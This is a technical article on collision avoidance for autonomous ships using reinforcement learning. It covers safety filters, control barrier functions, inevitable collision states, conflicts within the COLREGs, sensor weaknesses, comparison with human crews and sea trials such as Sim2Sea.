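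These results from real water are encouraging, but 40 encounters without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about 7 percent. The tugboat made a pre-programmed turn and had no RL agent. It also got both ships' positions from a motion-capture system, so the tests still relied on nearly exact measurements.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, relax that assumption. They trained an RL agent on noisy measurements of other ships and used a form of projection to correct its commands. They prove that the agent keeps a safe distance from one other ship, but only if that ship holds a constant velocity and a safe command always exists. The guarantee applies to the distance from the other ship's estimated position, which may differ from its true one. In simulations with ten other ships,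 more than in training, 82.0 percent of voyages succeeded.

Lercher and colleagues, including Krasowski and Althoff, extend the formal rules to more than two ships. They place avoiding collisions above the give-way and stand-on duties but, like the COLREGs, do not rank those two duties against each other. The ships propose complete trajectories to one another and settle on a combination in which no ship could better meet its own priorities by changing only its own trajectory.

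No ships collided in seven simulated encounters, each involving two to four ships. The ships broke 13 give-way or stand-on duties in total. For each violation, Lercher and colleagues could show that any alternative trajectory that met the duty better would have done worse on something at least as important, or on a duty that the rules do not rank relative to it.

This method doesn't use RL, and it requires every ship to communicate, follow the procedure and commit to a whole trajectory before the encounter begins. Two autonomous ships could do that, but the crew of an ordinary fishing boat probably would not. Lercher and colleagues and Dietrich and colleagues also formalised only the open-sea rules, so their work doesn't cover encounters next to a coastline or in a traffic lane.

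## Can a filter that corrects the agent's commands prevent every collision?

A safety filter checks each of the agent's commands just before the ship carries it out, and changes any that would lead into danger. Action masking works only if a checker can examine the possible actions one by one, whereas a filter can correct any combination of thrust and turning force. In simulations, filters have prevented most collisions, and in some tests all of them. The theory behind them offers a hard guarantee, but the filters researchers have built for ships only partly meet its conditions.

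### Choosing the closest safe command

In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023), Vaaler, Husa and colleagues put a *predictive safety filter* between a PPO agent and a simulated 1.26-metre model of a supply ship. At every time step, the filter searches for a plan of 50 half-second commands that keeps the ship safe for the next 25 seconds. If several exist, it chooses the one whose first command is closest to the agent's. The ship carries out only that first command, and then the filter makes a new plan.

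In symbols, the filter solves

minimize ‖u₀ − u_L‖²_W

Here u_L is the agent's command and u₀ is the first command of the plan. The matrix W sets how much a change in thrust counts compared with a change in turning force. The plan has to meet the following conditions, where i numbers the half-second steps:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x₀ = x(k) | The plan starts from the ship's current state x(k), which consists of its position, heading and velocities. |
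| xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) | Command uᵢ takes the ship from state xᵢ to state xᵢ₊₁, according to the equations of motion f. |
| u_min ≤ uᵢ ≤ u_max | Thrust and turning force stay within the ship's physical limits. |
| ν_min ≤ νᵢ ≤ ν_max | The velocities νᵢ (forwards, sideways and rate of turn) stay within set limits. |
| d(pᵢ, Oᵢ) ≥ d_safe | The distance d between the ship's position pᵢ and the predicted obstacles Oᵢ is always at least d_safe, here 5 metres. |
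| d(p₅₀, O₅₀) ≥ d_safe + d_f | At the end of the plan, the ship has an extra buffer of d_f. |
| ν₅₀ᵀ P ν₅₀ ≤ 1 | The final velocities are low enough, as measured by the matrix P, for the ship to stay within d_f of where the plan ends. |

If the agent's command is already the start of a safe plan, the solution is u₀ = u_L and the filter changes nothing.

Vaaler and colleagues chose W so that changing the turning force across its full range carries the same penalty as changing the thrust across a tenth of its range. The filter therefore usually steers around an obstacle instead of slowing down.

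The filter detects land with a simulated laser scanner and draws a circle with a radius of 8 metres around each detected point. It receives the position, shape and velocity of every other ship, draws a circle around each one, and assumes that each keeps its course and speed. Solving the problem takes less than 10 milliseconds on average, so the filter is fast enough to run on a real vessel.

### What happens after 25 seconds

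A plan that avoids collisions for 25 seconds could still end just in front of a rock. The model ship's top speed is about 0.6 metres per second, so it travels only 15 metres in that time. To prevent this, the last two conditions in the table require the plan to end in a *control invariant set*.

A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted command keeps the ship in the set. For example, a ship lying still in calm water stays where it is with the engine off, so that state alone forms such a set. If a control invariant set contains no collisions, a ship that starts in it can avoid collisions indefinitely.

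The set that Vaaler and colleagues use allows the ship to move a little. If d_f is 3 metres, the plan must end at least 8 metres from every obstacle, at velocities from which a simple backup controller can keep the ship within 3 metres of the plan's endpoint. The ship therefore stays at least 5 metres from every obstacle.

The final set also ensures that the filter doesn't run out of plans. After half a second, the ship has carried out the first command, and the other 49 are still safe. Adding one command from the backup controller gives a new plan of 50. So if a plan exists at the start of the voyage, one exists at every later step. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

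The version of the filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) also stores the last successful plan. If the optimizer finds no new plan, the system completes the stored one and then switches to the backup controller.

This argument gives a hard guarantee as long as the ship moves exactly as f predicts and the obstacles are where the plan puts them. The assumption about obstacles is reasonable for land. For other ships, the guarantee has a gap even if they sail perfectly straight, because the final condition uses their positions at the end of the plan and ignores where they go afterwards. If a ferry is 30 metres away at that moment and approaching at 1 metre per second, then half a minute later it will reach a vessel that holds its position. The filter will have made many new plans by then, but the proof does not ensure that any of them works.

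### Tests in random courses and recorded traffic

Vaaler and colleagues first tested their agents on three kinds of random course, with 100 episodes each. The first had eight stationary obstacles, the second had five stationary obstacles and five ships moving in straight lines, and the third added currents and other disturbing forces. The PPO agents without the filter avoided collisions in 98, 96 and 95 percent of episodes, respectively, while those with the filter avoided collisions in every episode.

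The difference between two collisions and none could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 11 to none over all 300 episodes is very unlikely to be. For each set of 100 episodes without a collision, the true collision rate could still be almost 3 percent.

The filter also protected the ship during training. Among stationary obstacles, the unfiltered agent crashed in about 40 percent of episodes in the first 200,000 time steps, while the filtered agent had no collisions.

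Vaaler and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair when other ships are moving, because the filter received those ships' velocities and the plain agent did not. When they gave the filter only the laser scanner, it no longer prevented every collision during training.

The agents then moved to three areas of the simulated Trondheim Fjord, with recorded traffic and added disturbances. The filtered agent collided 3 times in 300 episodes. It had no collisions while crossing the fjord near Trondheim, where the plain agent collided in 17 percent of episodes. It had one at Agdenes, the narrow entrance to the fjord, and two among the islands of Sorbuoya. The 95 percent upper bound on its collision rate for this mix of areas is about 2.6 percent.

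At Agdenes, another ship was crossing ahead of the agent at a safe distance. The filter predicted that the other ship would continue straight, but it turned to starboard, towards the agent. By then the two were too close for the agent's ship to get out of the way with the thrust it had.

If a ship moving at 1 metre per second turns by 45 degrees, it will be about 19 metres from its predicted position after 25 seconds. The filter's safety margin is small by comparison, at 5 metres plus the other ship's length. However, the other ship was repeating a recorded track and could not react.

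Vaaler and colleagues found it hard to identify the exact causes of the collisions in such complex surroundings. At Sorbuoya, the filter also kept some ships from reaching their goal. It keeps the ship 13 metres from every detected point of land, so it treats any gap narrower than 26 metres (about 20 times the length of the model ship) as closed. An agent surrounded by small islands would have had to turn back and look for another route, which it had seldom needed to do in training.

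### Does the agent come to rely on the filter?

An agent that trains with a working filter never collides, so it never receives the collision penalty. It might then learn to head straight for its goal and rely on the filter to avoid collisions.

Vaaler and colleagues tested this by training agents with the filter on, then switching it off for 100 random courses with stationary obstacles. During training, the agents could receive a penalty for being near obstacles, a penalty whenever the filter corrected them, both, or neither.

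| Penalties during training | Collision-free episodes with the filter off |
|---|---|
| For nearby obstacles and for corrections | 99% |
| For nearby obstacles only | 99% |
| For corrections only | 94% |
| Neither | 23% |

The agent without either penalty had clearly come to depend on the filter. The other three had learned to avoid obstacles themselves, and the difference between 94 and 99 percent could be due to chance. The test included no moving ships, so it doesn't show how these agents would cope with traffic if the filter failed.

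An agent that relies on the filter for all collision avoidance is a problem even while the filter is working. Vaaler and colleagues observed that the filter acts only just before a collision becomes unavoidable, when the ship is already very close to the obstacle. Such an agent will repeatedly bring the ship this close, where a small error in the predicted motion could cause a collision. Last-moment turns also conflict with the COLREGs.

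### Where the guarantee lapses

The mathematical guarantee requires *hard* constraints, which a plan may never violate. Vaaler and colleagues made the safety constraints *soft* so that the optimizer would always return an answer. In simplified form, the distance condition becomes

d(pᵢ, Oᵢ) ≥ d_safe − zᵢ, with zᵢ ≥ 0

The slack variable zᵢ is the number of metres by which a plan falls short of the safety distance, and the optimizer adds a penalty for it to the total value it minimizes. If no plan keeps the vessel 5 metres away, the filter may choose one that keeps it 3 metres away, with zᵢ = 2. If every plan leads to a collision, the filter still returns the plan with the lowest total value.

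Softening the constraints is sensible in practice, because a ship in trouble needs some command, and a filter with hard constraints could not give one if no safe plan existed. But a command from the filter then no longer proves that a safe plan exists. The filter now penalizes unsafe plans, as the agent's reward does, instead of ruling them out, although with a high enough penalty it chooses one only when it has no safe alternative.

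Vaaler and colleagues calculated the final set from linearized equations, which approximate the ship's motion near one steady state, and they left out part of the water resistance. They proved that the set is control invariant only for these simplified equations. They chose full speed ahead as the steady state, but a ship must slow down to stay near one spot, so the approximation may be poor in the situations where the backup controller is used. They recommend checking the set against the full equations and adjusting it until it passes.

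In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive safety filter fail. They propose a second optimization problem that always has a solution and gradually brings the system back to states where the original filter works. This gives the ship a way to recover, but it doesn't rule out a collision during the recovery.

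Their 2018 filter can also allow for errors in the model. It surrounds the planned path with a widening tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability, and it keeps the whole tube clear of danger. This gives a probability bound instead of a hard guarantee. Vaaler and colleagues name a robust filter of this kind as a key next step.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* does the same job without a 25-second plan. It is a formula, h(x), for the safety margin that the ship has left in state x. The margin is zero or positive in every state that the designer counts as safe, and none of those states is a collision. In each of them, at least one permitted command u must also satisfy

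ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ · h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but the closer it is to zero, the more slowly it must do so, which keeps it from falling below zero. The filter picks the command closest to the agent's from the permitted commands that satisfy this inequality.

The barrier certificates used to verify trained networks are similar to control barrier functions, with the sign reversed. But a certificate is valid only if the network always chooses a safe command, while a control barrier function only requires that a safe command exists, because the filter will find it. Control barrier functions are also closely related to predictive filters. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) points out that a predictive filter with recursive feasibility implicitly defines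 an invariant set of safe states, which a barrier function describes with an explicit formula.

The container ship from the barrier certificate example shows how the correction works. Its margin h is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance and a buffer of 100 metres. When the ship is travelling at 8 metres per second and is 1,000 metres from the obstacle, the margin is 233 metres. With γ = 0.01 per second, the filter lets the margin shrink by at most 2.33 metres per second. Holding speed, as the agent might command, would shrink it by 8 metres per second, so the filter makes the ship brake at 0.034 metres per second squared. As the margin approaches zero, the required braking approaches the ship's maximum of 0.048 metres per second squared.

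The formula must include the stopping distance. Without it, a ship 101 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 8 metres per second would have a margin of 1 metre and count as safe, even though no permitted command could stop the ship in time.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that researchers often make the mistake of choosing a formula based on distance alone and citing the general theorem without checking that a vehicle with limited braking or steering can always satisfy the inequality. Kim calls such a formula a candidate and argues that the resulting guarantee is circular, because it assumes that a controller capable of keeping the system safe exists.

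*Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat* (Trende and Ögren, 2026) provides this proof for a simple model of a boat that moves at a constant speed, cannot brake and has a limited turning rate. The obstacle is everything beyond a straight line, which may move at a constant velocity. The margin is the distance to the line minus the boat's radius and the space it needs to turn away.

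Trende and Ögren's boat has a turning radius of 10 metres at 5 metres per second. If it heads straight for a stationary line, it needs 10 metres to turn parallel to the line, plus 1 metre for its own size. They prove that the boat can avoid the line if it starts with enough space for such a turn, and that no controller can prevent a collision otherwise.

The proof requires that the line does not approach faster than the boat can move. In simulations with a single round obstacle, the boat had no collisions as long as the obstacle was slower than the boat. Trende and Ögren also tested the filter on a real hydrofoil boat with one stationary obstacle and one that moved at 1 metre per second. The boat kept a larger distance than in simulation, probably because it did not respond to turning commands exactly as the model predicted. The error was on the safe side here, but the proof does not cover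 it. Trende and Ögren left the COLREGs to future work.

Other ships don't have to hold a constant velocity if the filter allows for their worst-case movements. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that calculates at every moment which movement of each nearby vessel would reduce the margin fastest. The filter then picks a command that is safe even if the vessel makes that movement. This requires the other vessel's current state and the limits on its speed and turning, and the filtered boat must be able to move at least as fast.

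Paine and colleagues simulated small boats that all crossed the same 64-metre-wide circle at the same time. They ran 100,000 encounters with each method. They counted boats coming within 3 metres of each other as a collision, and within 10 metres as a near miss.

| Method | Collisions | Near misses | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGs behaviours only | 34 | 929 | 3.6% |
| Barrier filter only | 0 | 174 | 25% |
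| Both | 0 | 13 | 5.4% |

This is much stronger evidence than a few hundred episodes. If the encounters are independent, zero collisions in 100,000 encounters gives an upper bound of about 3 collisions per 100,000 similar encounters. But all the boats in each run used the same method, so a filtered boat met only other filtered boats. Paine and colleagues also tested the filter for about an hour on a river with three autonomous vessels and a boat whose driver sometimes deliberately ignored the COLREGs. The autonomous vessels avoided each other and the driver's boat.

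The barrier did not always hold. The filter was supposed to keep the boats about 15 metres apart, but with the filter alone they came within 10 metres of each other 174 times. Its model assumes that a boat can change its speed and rate of turn instantly, and it ignores wind and current. The filter also uses slack variables to relax the constraints when no command satisfies all of them. The large safety distance absorbed these errors in the simulations, but the mathematics does not show that it always will.

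### When the sensors are wrong

All of these filters depend on knowing where the other ships are. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (Menges, Von Brandis and Rasheed, 2024) added a predictive safety filter to a virtual copy of the Trondheim Fjord, along with a system that tracked other ships from AIS reports and simulated laser measurements. The tracking system's predictions were fairly accurate on open water but could become unstable near the coast. Menges and colleagues suspect that the cause was the game engine or the assumption that ships hold a constant velocity.

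The controller by Zhang and colleagues, from May 2026, takes account of how reliable the tracking is. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, estimates each ship's position and velocity and how large the errors are likely to be. The controller compares this predicted error, P_f, with an estimate of the actual error, P_m, based on how far new measurements differ from what the Kalman filter expected. The result is a trust factor:

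t = 1 / (1 + ‖P_f − P_m‖)

If the two agree, t is 1. If they differ by 1 on the normalized scale, t is 0.5. During training, PPO gives less weight to experience with a low trust factor when it learns how much reward to expect from a situation.

Once the agent is in use, a barrier function corrects its commands. As long as the ships are outside the required safety distance and getting closer, the margin is

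H = λ · χ · v_side² − v_close² + 2a · Δ · q² + Δ²/T²

- **v_close and v_side** are the speeds at which the ships approach each other and move sideways relative to the line between them.
- **Δ** is the distance left before they break the safety distance R.
- **χ** equals (d² − R²)/R², where d is the distance between the ships, so it grows as they move apart.
- **a** is the available braking, and **q** is the share of it that acts along the line between the ships.
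- **T** is the time the boat needs to turn by 90 degrees.
- **λ** is 1 if the other ship's position is exact, and smaller if it is uncertain. It is based on an error estimate at least as large as both P_f and P_m.

The last two terms allow the boat to approach another ship as long as it can still brake or turn away. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, a boat that isn't already turning needs about 2.5 seconds to turn 90 degrees. The turning term alone therefore permits a closing speed of 1.6 metres per second if Δ is 4 metres, but only 0.4 metres per second if Δ is 1 metre.

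The formula does not account for uncertainty in the position estimate when two ships approach each other head-on. Uncertainty enters only through λ, which multiplies the sideways speed, v_side. In a head-on approach v_side is zero, so the margin is the same whether the estimate is good or bad.

Zhang and colleagues tested the controller with simulated 2-metre boats in a square 32 metres wide, with three to ten other ships and 200 scenarios for each number of ships. The agent reached its goal in 83.6 percent of scenarios without a filter, 88.0 percent with an earlier type of barrier filter, and 93.6 percent with the new one. With ten other ships, it reached its goal in 68.5 percent of scenarios with the earlier filter and 82.0 percent with the new one. Even with the new filter, about 100 of the 1,600 scenarios ended in a collision or ran out of time.

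In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents without a command filter. For three seconds per voyage, they made the random measurement errors about ten times larger and delayed the data by two seconds, while the Kalman filter continued to assume normal conditions. Their agent collided in 8.5 percent of episodes and an ordinary PPO agent in 20.2 percent. An agent that also learned how uncertain its reward estimates were, but had no trust factor, collided in 13.7 percent. The difference between this agent and theirs was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much the trust factor contributes.

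The proof of safety covers only one other ship and assumes that a safe command always exists, which Kim says researchers need to prove. It also assumes that the boat's own position is known exactly and that H is still zero or positive each time new measurements arrive. If a sensor suddenly places the other ship several metres closer, H can become negative before the filter has a chance to act. In dense traffic, the controller adds a slack variable, and the hard guarantee no longer applies.

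## Could any controller, learned or not, promise zero collisions?

No controller can guarantee zero collisions, because in some situations nothing it does can prevent one. This is as true of human crews and conventional autopilots as it is of trained networks. A controller could meet the weaker guarantee of never *causing* a collision, but the COLREGs make even that difficult.

### Situations with no way out

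Roboticists use the term *inevitable collision state* for a situation in which it is already too late. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the concept, defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the vehicle follows. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) gives a formal version for aircraft, which in simplified notation is

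X_ICS = { x : every feasible path from x enters X⁻ }

Here x is the vehicle's current state, X⁻ contains the forbidden states, such as those inside a mountain, and a feasible path is one the vehicle can physically follow. If at least one feasible path from x avoids X⁻ forever, x is outside the set of states that make a collision inevitable. The states outside that set form the largest control invariant set without collisions, and any safety filter can at most keep the ship among them.

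Suppose a ship is moving at 8 metres per second along a channel too narrow to turn in, and a stranded barge blocks the way. The ship can slow down by at most 0.24 metres per second every second, the emergency limit in Krasowski and Althoff's simulations. It needs

8 / 0.24 = 33 seconds and 8² / (2 × 0.24) = 133 metres

to stop. If it starts braking 100 metres from the barge, it will still be moving at 4 metres per second when it hits. At 16 metres per second, it would need 533 metres to stop. *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook page, describes the same effect with a vehicle two metres from a wall at 100 kilometres per hour. At low speeds the region of inevitable collision is hardly larger than the obstacle itself, but it grows dramatically as the speed increases.

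A good controller can avoid the barge by braking earlier because the barge stays where it is, but another ship may keep moving towards the controlled ship. Suppose the controlled ship has stopped, and a ferry 2 kilometres away heads straight for it at 12 metres per second. The ferry arrives in less than three minutes. If the ship instead sails directly away at 8 metres per second and the ferry keeps steering towards it, the ferry gains 4 metres every second and catches up in about eight minutes. A small, agile boat might dodge a larger vessel for a while, but a 175-metre container ship can't rely on doing so.

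Ships sometimes collide with stationary vessels. Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* mentions a collision off East Yorkshire between the Solong, a container ship, and the Stena Immaculate, a tanker at anchor. Whoever was at fault, an anchored tanker has little chance of getting out of the way.

The ferry's crew could avoid the collision by turning away, but the ship cannot prevent it alone. A hard guarantee therefore cannot hold if its assumptions allow a faster vessel to steer freely. This argument depends only on the ship's physical limits, so it applies whether a neural network, a hand-written program or an experienced captain chooses the manoeuvre.

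According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, ensuring safety forever is impossible in general, although the paper does so in two special cases. The proofs for ships in the earlier sections also cover special cases, such as when the other ship holds its course.

A ship that stayed out of every position from which another vessel might force a collision could hardly enter a busy strait, because the area another vessel could reach within minutes can extend for kilometres. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues describe the same problem for robots among people. A robot that avoids every state in which a collision might be inevitable has to stop and wait too often, so they estimate the probability of a collision and accept a certain level of risk.

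### Promising not to be at fault

Krasowski and Althoff aim for legal safety, which means the vessel never causes a collision. This is a weaker promise than zero collisions, and it is possible because it depends mainly on what the vessel itself does.

The best-known version for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. It turns duties such as "do not hit the car in front" into formulas. The car behind must keep a distance of at least

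d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the response time is one second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the required distance is 103 metres. A driver who keeps this distance will not hit the car in front as long as these limits hold, but another car can still hit the driver's car from behind.

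Blame is harder to avoid at sea because the stand-on ship must eventually act if the give-way ship does nothing. A crew that holds its course until the collision has also broken the rules. To guarantee that a ship is blameless, its controller must therefore also do what it can about other crews' mistakes. Krasowski and Althoff's emergency controller attempts this, but without a proof that it succeeds.

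Designers of ground robots sometimes promise instead that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens. This suits ships badly because a large ship takes a long time to stop, and wind and current still move it after it does.

A ship can keep a fault-based promise and still sink in a collision that another ship causes. Such promises also give the designer too little reason to be cautious. Suppose two controllers obey every rule, but one passes other ships at 200 metres and the other at 800 metres where there is room. Neither ever causes a collision, but the second will probably be in fewer, because it has more time to respond when another crew makes a mistake.

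Even so, following the rules can save lives. In October 2023, the cargo ships Polesie and Verity collided in a traffic separation scheme in the German Bight, sinking Verity and killing five of its crew. In *Polesie/Verity report published* (2026), the head of the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) calls the loss "wholly avoidable" and says that neither ship applied the collision regulations diligently. According to Baird Maritime's *MAIB publishes report on deadly collision between two cargo ships*, the watch officers on both ships accepted passing too close and acted neither early nor clearly to avoid a collision. A controller that reliably followed the rules on either ship might well have prevented this accident.

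### When the rules contradict each other

A ship can promise to obey the rules only if obeying them is possible. With three or more ships, it sometimes isn't. Suppose a ferry is heading north, a tanker is approaching from the east and a cargo ship from the west, and all three are due to reach the same point at the same time. The COLREGs then give each ship the following duties:

| Ship | Duty towards one ship | Duty towards the other |
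|---|---|---|
| Ferry, heading north | Give way to the tanker, normally by turning right | Hold course and speed for the cargo ship |
| Tanker, heading west | Hold course and speed for the ferry | Turn right for the cargo ship, which it meets head-on |
| Cargo ship, heading east | Give way to the ferry, normally by turning right | Turn right for the tanker, which it meets head-on |

Only the cargo ship can fulfil both of its duties. The ferry and the tanker must each turn for one ship while holding their course for the other. Krasowski and Althoff point out that the COLREGs do not specify how to resolve such conflicts, which is why they studied only two ships. They also cite an earlier conclusion that regulators need to address the problem before autonomous vessels can enter commercial service.

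The ships in this example can easily avoid a collision. Suppose all three have the same speed and turn right by 45 degrees when each is 2 kilometres from the meeting point. If they keep to their new courses, no two come closer than 2 kilometres. But by turning, the ferry and the tanker each break a duty to hold their course.

A strict rule checker would find no permitted action for the ferry here, even though a safe one exists. A designer has to add a priority, such as turning whenever the duties conflict, and other crews may not expect it. Rule 2 allows an exception for immediate danger, but a programmer still has to decide when the danger is immediate and what the ship should do instead.

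### What the sensors miss

Even a perfect set of rules would not help with a boat that the controller cannot detect. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, compare the main sensors that ships carry. Each has its own weaknesses:

| Sensor | Resolution | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | About 10 m | Crews can switch it off, and signals can be false |
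| S-band radar | 10–30 m in distance, 1–2.3° in direction | Small targets, echoes from waves |
| X-band radar | 1–15 m in distance, 0.5–1° in direction | Rain, snow, echoes from waves |
| Laser scanner | About 2 cm in distance | Short to medium range, haze, rain, reflections from water |
| Camera | Individual pixels | Darkness, glare, haze, rain, snow |

At a distance of 5 kilometres, an angle of 1 to 2.3 degrees spans about 90 to 200 metres, so an S-band radar may show two fishing boats 80 metres apart as one. AIS can separate them, but only if both are transmitting. The AIS resolution of about 10 metres may also be too coarse for some controllers, such as Pham and colleagues' safety layer. However, satellite positioning errors usually change slowly, so consecutive AIS reports tend to be wrong in the same direction, which distorts speed estimates less than independent errors would.

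Combining sensors helps because they have different weaknesses, but bad weather can affect several at once. Suppose a ship has three sensors, and each misses 1 percent of small boats. If the misses were independent, all three would miss the same boat only once in a million boats. Now suppose one boat in 100 appears during a storm, when each sensor misses 20 percent, and each misses 0.8 percent the rest of the time. Each sensor still misses about 1 percent overall, but all three now miss about 80 boats in a million.

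Slowing down helps if the sensors eventually detect the boat. If a ship can detect a drifting boon only 50 metres ahead and can slow by 0.24 metres per second each second, it can stop in time from speeds of up to about 4.9 metres per second, or 9.5 knots, provided it reacts at once. If the boat is coming towards the ship, the ship has to go slower still. But if no sensor ever detects the boat, the controller has no reason to brake or turn. The same is true of a human lookout who cannot see it.

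### Are human crews a fairer standard?

Since nobody can promise zero collisions, it seems fairer to compare an autonomous ship with human crews, who also have collisions. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) covers 26,751 accidents and incidents from 2015 to 2024 that involved EU waters, EU-flagged ships or other substantial EU interests, including those of Norway and Iceland. Of the events that affected ships themselves, as opposed to events such as falls on board, 20.5 percent were collisions. That is about 4,600 collision records in ten years. Collisions caused 33.8 percent of the deaths in these events, more than any other type.

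EMSA measures accidents per ship, not per voyage or encounter. It reports an average of 131 accidents and incidents of all kinds per year for every 1,000 EU-flagged ships. If about a sixth of these are collisions, as the totals suggest, a ship averages one collision roughly every 45 years. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because one accident can produce several records and crews probably fail to report many minor incidents.

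A ferry with that record and 20 crossings a day would have one collision in about 330,000 crossings. By the 3/N rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that a controller does at least as well would require about a million test crossings without a collision. Pham and colleagues' best result was a far higher rate, about one collision in 90 voyages, though it is not directly comparable because it comes from crowded anchorages with replayed traffic.

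EMSA also links 78.8 percent of the contributing factors in investigated accidents to human actions or behaviour. Accident reports leave out the collisions that crews prevented, so this figure does not show that automation could prevent most accidents. A controller that never gets tired might still miss an ambiguous situation that an officer would have resolved over the radio. Still, human watchkeeping has clear room for improvement. According to Marina Civil, the UK investigators called for a fundamental reassessment of it in July 2025, after a series of serious collisions the year before.

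Whether a controller is "safer than people" also depends on which people it is compared with. The average includes crews as careless as those of Polesie and Verity, so a controller could be safer than average and still be more dangerous than a diligent crew on the same route. Such a controller would put passengers on a well-run ferry at greater risk, even if it made the average ship safer.

Collision rates for single ships can also fail to reveal faults that a whole fleet shares. A tired officer endangers one ship and those around it, whereas a fault in a network may affect every ship that uses it. A fair comparison with human crews would therefore have to test the controller on as many ships at once as the operator plans to run, much as Pham and colleagues tested copies of one policy together.

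## Why use reinforcement learning if it cannot promise safety?

The usual argument for reinforcement learning is that a controller can be worth using without a proof of safety. If a trained policy steers through heavy traffic better than any other controller, insisting on a guarantee could mean choosing one that causes more collisions. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on RL outperforming the alternatives. The evidence for that is mixed so far, and is strongest where another program checks the policy's commands.

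### The argument for a trained policy

A programmer who writes avoidance rules by hand has to foresee the situations the rules will cover. That is manageable with one other ship, but if the controlled ship can pass each of ten others on either side, there are 1,024 combinations, and islands, shallow water and currents rule out some of them. A planner that calculates a new route every few seconds doesn't need a rule for each combination, but it needs a model of how the ship moves and has to finish calculating in time.

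RL does most of its computation before the voyage, when the policy is trained on millions of simulated situations. On board, the computer only has to run a small network. The designer rewards results instead of prescribing manoeuvres, so training may produce a good manoeuvre that nobody thought of.

In 2020, Meyer and colleagues argued for reinforcement learning (RL) by listing eight drawbacks of earlier methods, including "excessive computation time requirements", trouble with several obstacles at once and the need for a precise model of the vessel. Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues, whose agent used numerical measures of collision risk, point to the "model-free and self-learning properties" of RL. In their 2025 survey of the field, *Towards LLM Enhanced Decision*, Wu, Liu and colleagues write that policies can learn "sophisticated maneuvers beyond human-defined rules".

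The same survey lists idealized assumptions, poor scalability and weak robustness in uncertain conditions as persistent limitations of RL for ships. Supporters of RL expect it to solve similar problems.

### Sim2Sea: from a simulator to a 17-ton vessel

*Sim2Sea*, from March 2026, offers some of the best evidence that a trained policy can handle confined water. The researchers trained a policy entirely in simulation, then used it to steer a 17-ton unmanned vessel at sea. They believe this was the first successful trial of its kind on a vessel that size.

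Their simulator models the forces on the hull, propeller and rudder, and runs many vessels in parallel. On a server graphics card, it simulated 65,536 vessels through 50 steering commands in 0.028 seconds. It also checks each vessel's whole path between time steps, so it is less likely to miss a brief collision.

The policy receives a sequence of recent observations, from which it can infer the vessel's momentum and the current, and a bird's-eye image of the coast and nearby ships. It then picks one of 18 headings.

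An action mask removes dangerous headings before the agent picks one. It uses *velocity obstacles*, each of which is the set of all velocities at which the vessel would hit another ship if both kept going straight. The mask blocks any heading that would lead to such a collision within a few control steps or take the vessel into the coast. With the mask, the learning algorithm PPO needed roughly half as many training steps as without it.

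The researchers also varied the simulation during training, a technique called domain randomization. They added small errors to the observations and commands, and changed the direction and strength of the current in each episode. A policy that succeeds under all these conditions is less likely to depend on inaccuracies in the simulator.

They tested the policy on two maps, each 2 kilometres square, with three stationary and three moving obstacles. One shows a coast with fish farms, the other a port behind a narrow gap in a breakwater.

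| Method | Coast: reached goal | Port: reached goal |
|---|---|---|
| *Sim2Sea* policy with mask | 93% | 90% |
| RL with the COLREGs in the reward | 83% | 77% |
| RL with velocity obstacles in the reward | 77% | 47% |
| Velocity obstacles without learning | 70% | 67% |

Each percentage comes from at most about 30 voyages, so the lead over the agent with the COLREGs in its reward could be chance. The lead over the controller without learning is more convincing, at 23 percentage points on both maps. However, that controller is a fairly weak baseline because it doesn't account for the vessel's inertia and steering delays. In the port, it still did better than one of the two agents that learned without a mask.

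The results therefore support combining a learned policy with a safety layer more than using RL alone. Even this combination failed on 7 to 10 percent of voyages, and the success rates don't show how many of those failures were collisions.

At sea, the vessel travelled at a fixed 10 knots, and the policy set a new heading every second. The coast and the stationary obstacles existed only on the computer's map, but the system also received AIS signals from real ships in the area. An operator on board could take over at any time. The vessel completed both routes smoothly and without a collision, but the researchers don't report how many trials they ran, so readers cannot estimate a collision rate.

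They also tried two reduced versions of the policy on the vessel. The one trained without domain randomization kept swinging from side to side. The one without a memory of earlier observations steered erratically and collided, presumably with virtual obstacles, even though it had the same mask. The mask assumes that the vessel moves in a straight line as soon as it receives a new heading, so it evidently cannot make up for a policy that handles the vessel badly.

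The trial also shows the limits of the "model-free" advantage. PPO doesn't use equations of motion, but the simulator it trains in does. Domain randomization still helps, because it lets the designer use a rougher model.

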